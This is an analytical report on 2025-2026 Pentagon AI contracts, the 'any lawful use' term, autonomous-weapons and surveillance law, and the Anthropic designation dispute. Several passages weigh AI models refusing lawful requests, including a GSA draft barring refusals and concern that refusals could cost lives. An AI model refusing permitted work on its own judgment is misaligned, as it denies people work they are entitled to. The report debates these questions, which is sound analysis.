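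Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, thinks the files cast doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later defended in public, since both had already signed contracts to build "autonomous systems". That phrase is weak evidence, because it covers cargo drones as well as weapons, and the contracts list it beside intelligence analysis and cybersecurity as areas where better models could help. Goodfriend's claim that the developers were much more closely involved in the Pentagon's AI work than outsiders had understood is better supported. Nothing in their 2025 announcements suggested joint exercises or regular threat briefings.

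Later amendments to the contracts added items that the developers must deliver, but the government redacted the descriptions of these items, citing military secrecy and business confidentiality.

OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026 is a partial exception. A legible passage provides for the company's engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. A section titled "System Oversight" is entirely blacked out. The files on Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence about those companies' terms, because the Pentagon had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

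OpenAI and the Pentagon say that one version of OpenAI's agreement, which has a clause on how seldom its models should refuse requests, was only a draft. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the outlet had requested only final, signed documents, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was one but later withdrew the confirmation. The provisions that appear in all four companies' 2025 contracts are safer evidence, both because they are shared and because nobody has disputed them.

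### What the developers stood to gain

The developers' prices elsewhere suggest that they cared more about getting into government than about being paid right away. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for agencies across the government, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches for $1 (GSA 2025). OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes a similar later deal, in which the company waived its license fee, normally $15 per user per month, for federal, state and local governments and halved its usage prices. Companies often sell cheaply to customers they expect to keep, and government offices that build their routines around one model may be slow to leave it.

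Access to classified work mattered more to OpenAI, Google and xAI than to Anthropic, whose models were already on classified networks through Palantir. The other three used the 2025 agreements to develop tools that they then agreed to bring to those networks in 2026. For them, the contract was a way to catch up with Anthropic, which could be worth far more than $25 million a quarter.

The awards also helped the companies' reputations, and xAI probably gained the most. It won the same contract ceiling as Google while its chatbot, Grok, was under scrutiny for racist and antisemitic posts, including one in which it called itself "MechaHitler". Albon notes that President Trump had also threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies after the two men fell out. Right after the Pentagon's announcement, xAI introduced a line of government products called Grok for Government. OpenAI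 had similarly used its award to launch OpenAI for Government in June.

The award showed how much Google's attitude to military work had changed since Project Maven. Kelly (2025), a vice president in its public-sector business, described the contract as the next step in a "long-standing collaboration" with the Pentagon.

Later orders are harder to trace to the awards. In October 2025 US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in cyberspace, signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training". It committed the full $3.5 million at once, according to HigherGov, 75% more than the CDAO had committed. Poulson calls this OpenAI's largest publicly recorded payment from the federal government. The CDAO's award, made four months earlier, may have contributed to the order. But OpenAI board member Paul Nakasone used to lead Cyber Command, and the public record does not explain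 why the command chose the company.

The Pentagon controlled nearly all of these benefits. It could leave the other 99% of the ceiling unspent, award the production contract to another company or keep a model off its networks, and it had already received a good deal of the developers' knowledge. Together these gave it more leverage than the committed sums alone would have. Its leverage was weakest against Anthropic, which was already on classified networks and whose commercial sales were growing so fast that the remaining benefits mattered less to it every quarter.

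### GenAI.mil and its long wait for a second model

GenAI.mil was potentially a much bigger opening than any prototype. The department launched it for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Vincent dates the launch to December 2025, but Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, wrote in February that it had happened in January. December is almost certainly right, because the War Department reported on May 1 that the portal had been running for five months.

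Officials said at the launch that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini. Two of them joined almost nine months later, and the third never did.

| Model | Announced for GenAI.mil | Available to users |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | December 2025 | December 2025 |
| ChatGPT | December 2025; again by OpenAI in February 2026 | August 31, 2026 |
| Grok | December 2025 | August 31, 2026 |
| Claude | December 2025 | Never added, because of the dispute |

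Some of the confusion over ChatGPT arose because OpenAI announced access on February 9, 2026, but users had to wait more than six months to get it. Until then, Google was the only AI provider on the portal, so the 1.3 million people who had used the portal by May had used Gemini. This gave Google a long head start in making its product familiar across the military.

The versions of ChatGPT and Grok that arrived in August are approved for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon intends ChatGPT for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and one of Vincent's examples is filling out travel forms. Few people would object to such uses on ethical grounds, yet OpenAI hesitated for months before agreeing to take part. According to Albergotti, the company worried that its employees might not accept the deal, because the Pentagon wanted ChatGPT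 for "all lawful uses" and would not let OpenAI add its own limits.

In June 2025 OpenAI said that every use under its new contract must follow its usage policies. Eight months later it agreed to supply a portal that the Pentagon was demanding be free of such limits. OpenAI clearly wanted the users, so part of the change was voluntary. But it took months to decide, which it would not have needed if it had been eager to drop its restrictions, so the agreement is better evidence of leverage than anything in the 2024 policy changes. The Pentagon got the concession by making access to some 3 million people depend on a contract term, before it had publicly threatened anyone.

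## The "any lawful use" term and the argument over who sets limits

In a January 9, 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials across the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services (Department of War, 2026). This was the demand that made OpenAI hesitate over GenAI.mil. The Pentagon had asked much the same of Anthropic the previous fall, and the memorandum made it a rule for every supplier.

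### What Hegseth ordered

Most of the memorandum is about getting AI into use faster. It sets up seven projects, including one to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The order on contracts takes up part of one paragraph near the end. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to add the standard "any lawful use" language to contracts.

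Hegseth did not define "lawful" or supply the wording of the clause. The order covers any contract "through which AI services are procured", which is broad enough to include products like Palantir's that run on another company's model. It is unclear whether officials also had to reopen existing contracts. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a standard clause since then, and may have negotiated the wording separately with each supplier.

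Hegseth also wanted suppliers to get their newest models to the military within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what people intend.) The target was ambitious, since ChatGPT took more than six months to reach GenAI.mil after OpenAI announced the deployment.

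The other condition was "objectivity". Hegseth ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks. President Trump had made a similar demand of all agencies in July 2025. The Pentagon's detailed instructions for carrying out his order are dated October 20, 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates that help officials decide which documents to request, tell bidders what to submit, and write the requirement into the contract.

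Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called the president's requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". A vague standard can still be useful to a customer, because an official who disliked a developer could judge its model insufficiently objective, and the developer would struggle to prove otherwise.

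Hegseth also told program managers to buy AI systems with open, documented interfaces, so that another company could replace a part without the main contractor's help. This may give the Pentagon more leverage than the objectivity benchmarks do, because a supplier that is easy to replace has little power to insist on its own terms.

### Autonomous weapons

Suppose a military office wants a drone that identifies enemy vehicles from its camera feed and fires at them without human approval. Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous weapons would bar the office from using Claude in the drone. An "any lawful use" term would not, because neither US law nor any treaty the United States has joined bans such weapons as a class. The drone would still have to comply with the Pentagon's own policy and the general law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and avoid excessive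 civilian harm.

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let the people who command or operate a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." It does not require a person to approve each shot.

The office would need two rounds of approval for its drone. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before the drone goes into service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. Engineers must also test it in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The tests must give enough confidence that the drone will attack only within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or get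 further input from its operator.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, such as a supervised system that protects a ship from sudden missile attacks and fires only at objects. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber operations or software that is not part of a weapon system. It therefore probably does not cover a model in Maven that ranks targets for an officer, however heavily the officer relies on the ranking.

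Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping ambiguities from the directive's 2012 version, and discussed the phrase about human judgment in particular. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase had long been central to the US position in United Nations talks, so changing it would have been a major step. The directive binds only the Pentagon. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it does not cover the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations abroad.

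The Pentagon can revise the directive at any time. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version without a vote in Congress. A defense law passed that December requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of a change, but does not give them a veto.

Hegseth's memorandum makes a looser directive more plausible. He listed testing and certification rules among the "blockers" that officials should remove if the rules slow AI adoption, and told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his orders. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", which include the directive. The memorandum does not mention the approvals for autonomous weapons, and the board may never waive them. But a developer that accepts "any lawful use" accepts the Pentagon's rules as they change, unless its contract holds the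 Pentagon to an earlier version, as OpenAI says its agreement does.

### Data on Americans that anyone can buy

The limits on surveillance come from the Constitution, statutes and a presidential order, and they leave a large gap. Suppose a Pentagon intelligence office buys a year of phone location records from a data broker, a company that collects personal information from apps and advertisers and sells it. The records identify phones by numeric codes rather than names. An analyst asks a model to find every phone that was often at a certain foreign consulate, work out who owns each one from where the phone is at night, and use other purchased data to write profiles of the owners, many of whom are Americans.

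The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and often requires the government to get a judge's warrant first. But the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that people generally lose this protection for information they hand to a company, such as bank records or the numbers they dial. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for phone location records. Police had used a court order to make phone companies hand over a suspect's records, and the Court held that they needed a warrant to get a week or more of them. The Court did not decide whether agencies can buy similar records, and it said it was not considering methods of collecting information for national security.

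The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it had bought. The agency said it had approved searches of Americans' location data five times in two and a half years, which is far short of mass surveillance. A court might reject the agency's reading of *Carpenter*, but in the meantime its analysts could rely on it.

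The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, requires approval from a special court for most electronic surveillance of people in the United States for intelligence purposes. It deals mainly with intercepting communications and forcing companies to hand over records, and an agency that buys data from a willing seller does neither. In 2008 Congress added section 702, which lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. This also picks up messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. An "any lawful use" term would let agencies use a model to go through the collected messages, within the rules for searching them.

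Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, covers much of the intelligence work that FISA does not. It lets intelligence agencies collect information about Americans only in certain categories and under procedures that the attorney general has approved. One category is publicly available information, which the Pentagon's procedures define to include data that the public can buy. But the procedures forbid agencies to collect information solely to monitor speech and other activity protected by the First Amendment. A president can change the order without Congress.

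The consulate search is therefore probably lawful if the office has a genuine counterintelligence purpose. All these rules restrict how an agency obtains information much more than what it can infer from it. This mattered less when analysts had to assemble each profile by hand. A model can profile everyone in the database, and the law has no separate category of "mass surveillance" that would stop it.

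### Should suppliers set limits?

The Pentagon argues that suppliers should not decide which lawful operations the military carries out. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as objecting to putting "the rules and the policies of the United States military" in one company's hands. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's executives as they can a president or a member of Congress. If every developer wrote its own rules, officers would also have to remember which uses were allowed for each model.

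This objection is strong against a company that tries to choose the military's missions, but weaker against one that announces its limits before a sale, because the Pentagon can then buy from someone else. Anthropic's limits worked almost like a veto only because the Pentagon had let itself depend on one model for classified work, which Michael himself called a mistake. If the Pentagon had several suppliers, one company's refusal would be an inconvenience. But if it puts "any lawful use" into every contract, it can't buy from a developer that wants to keep some limits, even when that developer has the best model for an unrelated job.

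The argument that elected officials should set the limits also justifies less than the Pentagon asks for. Congress did not vote on Hegseth's memorandum or the autonomous weapons directive. Both come from officials appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. These officials have far more democratic authority than a company does, but when they decide what is lawful, they are judging the limits of their own power, often in secret.

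The Pentagon also worries that a supplier could interfere during a war. For Claude this risk was mostly theoretical, since the federal court in California found that Anthropic could not see or block the military's prompts. A breach of contract might lead to a lawsuit or a canceled renewal, but it could not stop a mission.

A more realistic danger is that the model itself will refuse a request. Refusals like those the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered with the commercial Claude could lead to deaths during an attack. A contract clause does not change how a model is trained, so the Pentagon would have to test for refusals and get the developer to fix them. Anthropic had already tried to fix them in Claude Gov.

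The developers' best-known argument is about reliability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day be important for defense. On this view, the restriction protects the user, like an aircraft maker's limit on speed, and the developer can relax it as the models improve.

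If the Pentagon follows its own directive, the restriction adds little, because an unreliable weapon should fail the required tests. The restriction matters if officials rush or waive those tests. A developer knows a lot about how its model fails, while the military knows more about the battlefield. Neither can judge the finished weapon very well alone, which is a reason not to let either decide alone. The Pentagon is also right that a restriction based on "not reliable enough" has no clear end point when the company decides what counts as enough.

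The developers argue that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. This is probably their strongest argument, because the consulate search shows a gap in the law that nobody intended. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, and called it illegal. Wiretapping without a court order is largely illegal, but it is doubtful that the law bars mass surveillance using purchased data.

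If the Pentagon never intends to do what Anthropic prohibited, the restriction should barely affect it. Officials can reply that "mass surveillance" is vague, and that they do not want to argue with a company about whether a particular database search counts. Anthropic's two restrictions were narrow, but officials can also ask where such limits would end, since a supplier that may refuse one lawful use on moral grounds could later refuse to support a particular war.

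Developers also point out that commercial licenses often restrict how customers use a product. Federal procurement rules have long required agencies to buy commercial software on the terms offered to the public, as long as those terms are consistent with federal law and meet the government's needs. A usage policy in a government contract was therefore not strange. But the precedent is limited, because most software licenses protect the seller's income or limit its liability, and few prohibit part of the buyer's core work. The Pentagon can also argue that a restricted model does not meet its needs, and most of those procurement rules do not apply to the prototype agreements of 2025.

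A third position is that Congress should set the limits. A statute would bind every supplier and every later administration, and a defense secretary could not rewrite it alone. For example, Congress could require a warrant for purchased data or turn parts of Directive 3000.09 into law. Toh and Mullins see the dispute as a reminder of Silicon Valley's outsized influence on how the United States fights, whatever one thinks of Anthropic's restrictions. Legislation would reduce that influence without leaving every decision to the Pentagon.

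This is the most convincing answer to who has the authority, but it does not settle what should happen until Congress acts. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to restrict agencies' purchases of data, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress might also side with the Pentagon and ban suppliers' restrictions. Until it decides, the contract is the only possible limit from outside the executive branch on these uses where no law covers them.

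### The attempt to extend the term to civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a similar term in March 2026. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given agencies an irrevocable license to use a model "for any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. The clause would have overridden any conflicting usage policy, including that of a developer selling through another contractor.

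GSA's draft went further than Hegseth's memorandum on refusals. Under the draft, a model "must not refuse" a request because of its supplier's discretionary policies, although GSA added that this did not require retraining. A developer could have complied by switching off a separate filter, but it is unclear what it should have done about refusals trained into the model. The draft did let an agency and a supplier agree on different license terms for a particular order.

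Industry objected to the unlimited license, a ban on foreign components and other parts of the draft, according to the law firm Jenner & Block (2026). In June, GSA published a much narrower version that limited the government's use to the purposes of each contract and to the model's commercially available features (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Jenner & Block reports that GSA also dropped the rule against refusals.

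GSA put its final clause into effect on October 19, ahead of formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reviews the changes since June and mentions no return of the broad license. The clause still takes precedence over conflicting supplier policies, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Suppliers must also warn the government within seven days of a change that significantly weakens a model's safety guardrails. Hegseth's memorandum, by contrast, treats suppliers' limits mainly as obstacles.

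The way the two agencies negotiated may help explain why GSA backed down and the Pentagon did not. GSA put its terms to the whole industry in public and received more than 75 comments over the summer. Companies could object together, so none had to risk losing business by refusing alone. The Pentagon negotiated with developers separately and mostly in private, so each had to worry that its rivals would sign. The comparison is imperfect because GSA's draft contained many other burdens and civilian agencies had less need for the broad license.

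GSA's clause still gives it some leverage over vendors, because the government can test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Will that the final wording was better balanced but could still let an official try "to force the hand of a vendor". So far GSA has not used this leverage to exclude Anthropic. On October 27 it expanded its purchasing agreement with the company and announced a 40% discount on usage-based prices for federal agencies (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

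## How the Pentagon pressed Anthropic, January to March 2026

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. The Pentagon was still relying on Claude for classified work at the time. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), some officials gave Anthropic much of the credit for the US being perhaps 6 to 12 months ahead of China in using AI for defense.

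Anthropic had already made concessions in the talks over GenAI.mil. By January it was apparently defending only its two restrictions, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### The talks between Michael and Amodei

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, negotiated directly with Amodei, trading emails and draft clauses from December 4 to March 4. Many of the emails later became public in court. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael calling the two restrictions "just not workable" and offering Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". Michael also rejected any distinction between offensive and defensive weapons.

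Amodei replied on January 15 that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing how its models fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the military conducts operations. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if Anthropic was the wrong one.

A meeting in early December had already strained relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Michael asked Amodei to imagine hypersonic missiles flying toward the United States and a Claude model that could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged him, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). Michael later swore in court that at a meeting on December 4, probably the same one, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a restriction. He took this as a demand for a role in approving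 operations. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) denies that the company ever asked for such a role.

Both accounts could be honest. Anthropic may have thought that offering exceptions was flexible, while an officer with minutes to respond to an attack would hear that someone at a company had to answer the phone first. Michael's worry was reasonable here, but the two sides could have addressed it by writing the exceptions into the contract in advance.

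### What Anthropic asked about Venezuela

In early January, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Two people with knowledge of the operation told Axios that the military used Claude during it (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). Afterward, someone at Anthropic asked someone at Palantir about the operation. Accounts of that conversation differ, mainly over what the question implied.

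A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, which suggested that the company might disapprove. Fortune (2026), citing The Hill, reported that a top Anthropic official contacted a senior Palantir executive, who took the question as disapproval. The newsletter Natural 20, citing Semafor, reported that an Anthropic employee raised the question at a routine meeting between the two companies. Amodei told the Pentagon before the exclusion that Anthropic did not object to the use, and the government does not dispute that he said so.

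The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell from the government's evidence whether the Anthropic executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law, morality or something else. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use. He also wrote that the existing contract clearly permitted the use, so Anthropic would have had no contractual ground to object.

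This is weak evidence that Anthropic disapproved of the raid, and even weaker evidence that it would interfere with the next one. But the question mattered because it made officials notice how much the Pentagon relied on Anthropic. Michael said on a podcast in March that this discovery had come as a shock and led to the break (reported in Fortune, 2026). A commander planning another raid would want to know that the supplier could not withdraw its model or impose new limits afterward.

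### The ultimatum and the refusal

On February 24 Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth in Washington. By Heck's account, which the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said the Pentagon had other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

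Hegseth ended the meeting with a deadline. If Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. The press reported the ultimatum almost immediately. One official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now", which probably weakened Hegseth's bargaining position.

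Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that the threats "do not change our position". He repeated the offer of a smooth transition and said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making autonomous weapons more reliable. The company said it was not walking away from the talks (O'Brien 2026). Michael responded by calling Amodei a liar with a "God complex" (Fortune 2026).

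It is unclear how far apart the Pentagon and Anthropic were by then. Amodei emailed Michael that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". But in an internal memo that leaked a few days later, he wrote that near the end the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase, about "analysis of bulk acquired data" (quoted in TechYes' *Anthropic pentagon discussions ai deal* (2026)). Amodei may have been describing different drafts. He later apologized for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views, so it is weak evidence by itself. If the detail is right, the last disagreement was over purchased data, where the law leaves the largest gap. Deleting the phrase would have given up much of the surveillance restriction.

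At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation on X. He said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic" and called the decision final. Michael wrote the risk analysis on March 2, Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4.

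### What each threat would have done

The Pentagon's simplest threat was to cancel its agreement with Anthropic, and Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon had the right to do so. Under ordinary procurement rules, an agency can end a contract when that suits the government, decline to sign another, or negotiate with a main contractor to remove a subcontractor. Anthropic's prototype agreement probably had its own termination terms. Canceling that agreement would not have removed Claude from Palantir's software, so the Pentagon would also have needed Palantir to replace Claude.

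The president's order extended the cancellations to civilian agencies. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the platform it provides to other agencies, and State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". A court halted the directive on March 26. Anthropic said in its April brief that Hegseth had canceled the Pentagon agreement, but the government later argued in the California case that Anthropic's federal contracts were still in place. It is therefore unclear from the public record when, or whether, the agreement formally ended.

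The designation went further, barring Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's covered systems, whether directly or through another contractor. Hegseth carried out this threat, but the designation he signed was much narrower than the one he had announced. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that it covered only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Government lawyers likewise told the court in March that contractors could keep using Claude for other work, and later conceded that no statute supported the ban on all commercial activity.

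The broader announcement could frighten companies even if it was unlawful. A contractor that read Hegseth's post in February could not have known that his lawyers would abandon it, and the Pentagon could quietly decline to renew the contract of anyone who ignored it. The California court cited evidence that several law firms had advised military contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

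Hegseth never carried out the third threat, to use the Defense Production Act. The 1950 law lets the president require companies to accept orders that serve national defense and to fill them ahead of others. Ordering Claude on Anthropic's existing terms would have achieved nothing, because Anthropic was already willing to sell on those terms. Ordering the same model without the two restrictions would have given the Pentagon the clause it wanted, but the rules under the act let a company reject an order when the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage restrictions were among those terms, and the government could have argued that Claude Gov was a special product with negotiated terms anyway.

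Axios described a more ambitious version, in which the government would force Anthropic to tailor its model to the military's needs. That might have meant ordering engineers to retrain Claude, and a law about accepting and prioritizing orders probably does not reach that far. Even if it did, the Pentagon would have depended on the goodwill of engineers it was about to accuse of being potential saboteurs. The government has not explained why it dropped the idea.

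### Can a product be both indispensable and a security risk?

Amodei called the second and third threats "inherently contradictory", since the Pentagon would be treating Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it. The California court made the same point, adding that Hegseth wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months and that Michael was still trying to reach a deal after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat.

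Logically, the objection is too strong, because a country can be in danger precisely because it depends on a single foreign supplier for a vital part. Michael made roughly this argument on March 2, when he wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, because a company with such terms could seek an "operational veto" over the military. Such a veto would matter more as Claude became more useful. A six-month phase-out also makes sense if the military cannot yet work without the product.

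Dependence on one supplier calls for a second, which the Pentagon was already seeking. The designation is for a different risk, that an adversary will sabotage a system. Michael first warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic explained that it had no access to the models once the Pentagon had installed them, the government stopped relying on Michael's warning and argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version, whatever the contract allowed.

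That argument is hard to reconcile with the ultimatum. Hegseth had offered to drop the designation if Anthropic signed, but a signature would not have made the Pentagon any safer if Anthropic might tamper with Claude regardless of the contract. As Anthropic's lawyers pointed out, a real saboteur would have accepted the terms and kept quiet. The worry about dependence was probably sincere, but the claim about sabotage looks more like a legal means of imposing a punishment that Hegseth had already announced.

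### Why the response was so severe

The government says it acted because Anthropic refused the contract term. It argues that it would have reached the same judgment if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly, and notes that Amodei had talked about AI safety for years without any such consequence. The refusal was clearly a necessary cause, since Hegseth tied the threat to it and developers that accepted the term were not punished. But it explains the contract's cancellation much better than it explains the government's other measures. Judge Rita Lin observed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that the president's ban would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, and that use has nothing to do with who controls military operations.

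Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Much of the evidence is in the officials' own words. Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his risk analysis, and Hegseth attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026), written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, also criticized officials for making flimsy security claims and lambasting companies on social media.

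The timing only partly fits Lin's account. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal, so the refusal cannot have caused it. But Amodei had published an essay in January calling for hard limits on AI abuses by democracies, and had given The New York Times an interview on the subject on February 12. Officials were also talking to reporters about the dispute.

The third explanation is politics. Before the 2024 election, Amodei had urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris and called Trump a "feudal warlord". In 2025, Anthropic hired former Biden officials and lobbied against a bill to stop states from regulating AI. That October, David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, accused the company of "fear-mongering" to shape regulation in its favor. In his leaked memo, Amodei blamed the break partly on Anthropic's failure to donate to Trump or give him "dictator-style praise".

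Trump's description of Anthropic as a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" supports this explanation, but politics alone cannot explain what happened in February, because the Pentagon gave the company a contract in July 2025, when the quarrel was already well under way. Politics may have made officials less patient, and it helps explain why a dispute over military contracts spread to the whole government. Michael's disclosures also show that he held stock in xAI, a direct competitor. No evidence has emerged that this affected his decisions, and Trump and Hegseth gave the orders.

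Most plausibly, Anthropic lost its Pentagon work because of the contract term, and the public argument, on top of older political hostility, made the punishment much harsher. Lin's view of the motive may not settle the question. In September, after Lin's final ruling, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in Anthropic's separate case, Reuters reported.

### Why Anthropic kept its terms

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the Pentagon agreement, but the other threats were serious. It later told the court that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company seeking an injunction has reason to estimate high, but even a fraction of that would have been a lot to lose over two restrictions that, as far as Amodei knew, had never hindered the military.

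One reason for Anthropic to refuse the ultimatum was that it had made safety its founding purpose. The company told the court that giving up its remaining restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Dropping them under threat would also have shown other large customers and governments that its restrictions were negotiable, and because the ultimatum was public, Amodei could no longer compromise quietly. Anthropic had been persuaded to drop most of its restrictions during months of private bargaining, but it made no further concessions during the three days of public threats.

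The company also had reasons to doubt that the threats would hold. Officials kept saying how much they needed Claude. The law behind the designation was narrow, and Anthropic expected to win in court.

The two sides kept negotiating after Hegseth's announcement. On the morning of March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought so too. The next day Michael announced that there was no active negotiation. By then the Pentagon had little left to threaten Anthropic with. Anthropic had already suffered the penalty, Hegseth had called it final, and the company could ask a judge to lift it without giving up either restriction.

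## What OpenAI, Google, xAI and other suppliers agreed to

By March 5, 2026, when Michael declared the talks with Anthropic over, two of its competitors had agreed to put their models on classified networks. xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard by February 23, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). OpenAI signed on February 27, hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. Google followed in April, and on May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including these three.

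Only OpenAI has published any of its contract, releasing two paragraphs in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It claimed to have secured the same two limits as Anthropic, plus one on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It also said the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's.

### Lawful purposes and autonomous weapons

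The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The last two conditions could limit use more than the law does, but the published text does not define them, and the military sets its own operational requirements. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, doubt that any established protocols exist yet and think the Pentagon could write them itself.

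The next sentence bars the models from "independently" directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and from taking over other high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a person. No US law bans the drone in the earlier example, which picks out enemy vehicles and fires without approval, and Directive 3000.09 does not require human control of each attack. If that drone passed the Pentagon's reviews, it would therefore probably comply with OpenAI's contract. Another sentence repeats the directive's testing requirement.

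OpenAI replies that the contract refers to these laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to follow the current standards even if it later relaxed them. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld argue that courts would not read it that way. They cite *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), in which a couple lost their free lifetime rail passes because Congress later banned them. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had promised to comply with all applicable laws, and the Supreme Court took this to include laws passed later.

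These cases are a weaker guide than the two writers suggest, because they concern new laws that interfered with an earlier promise. OpenAI worries that the Pentagon will loosen its rules, but a looser directive would not make it illegal to keep testing weapons to the 2023 standard. In *Winstar*, the Court also held the government liable for breaking its promises to the banks.

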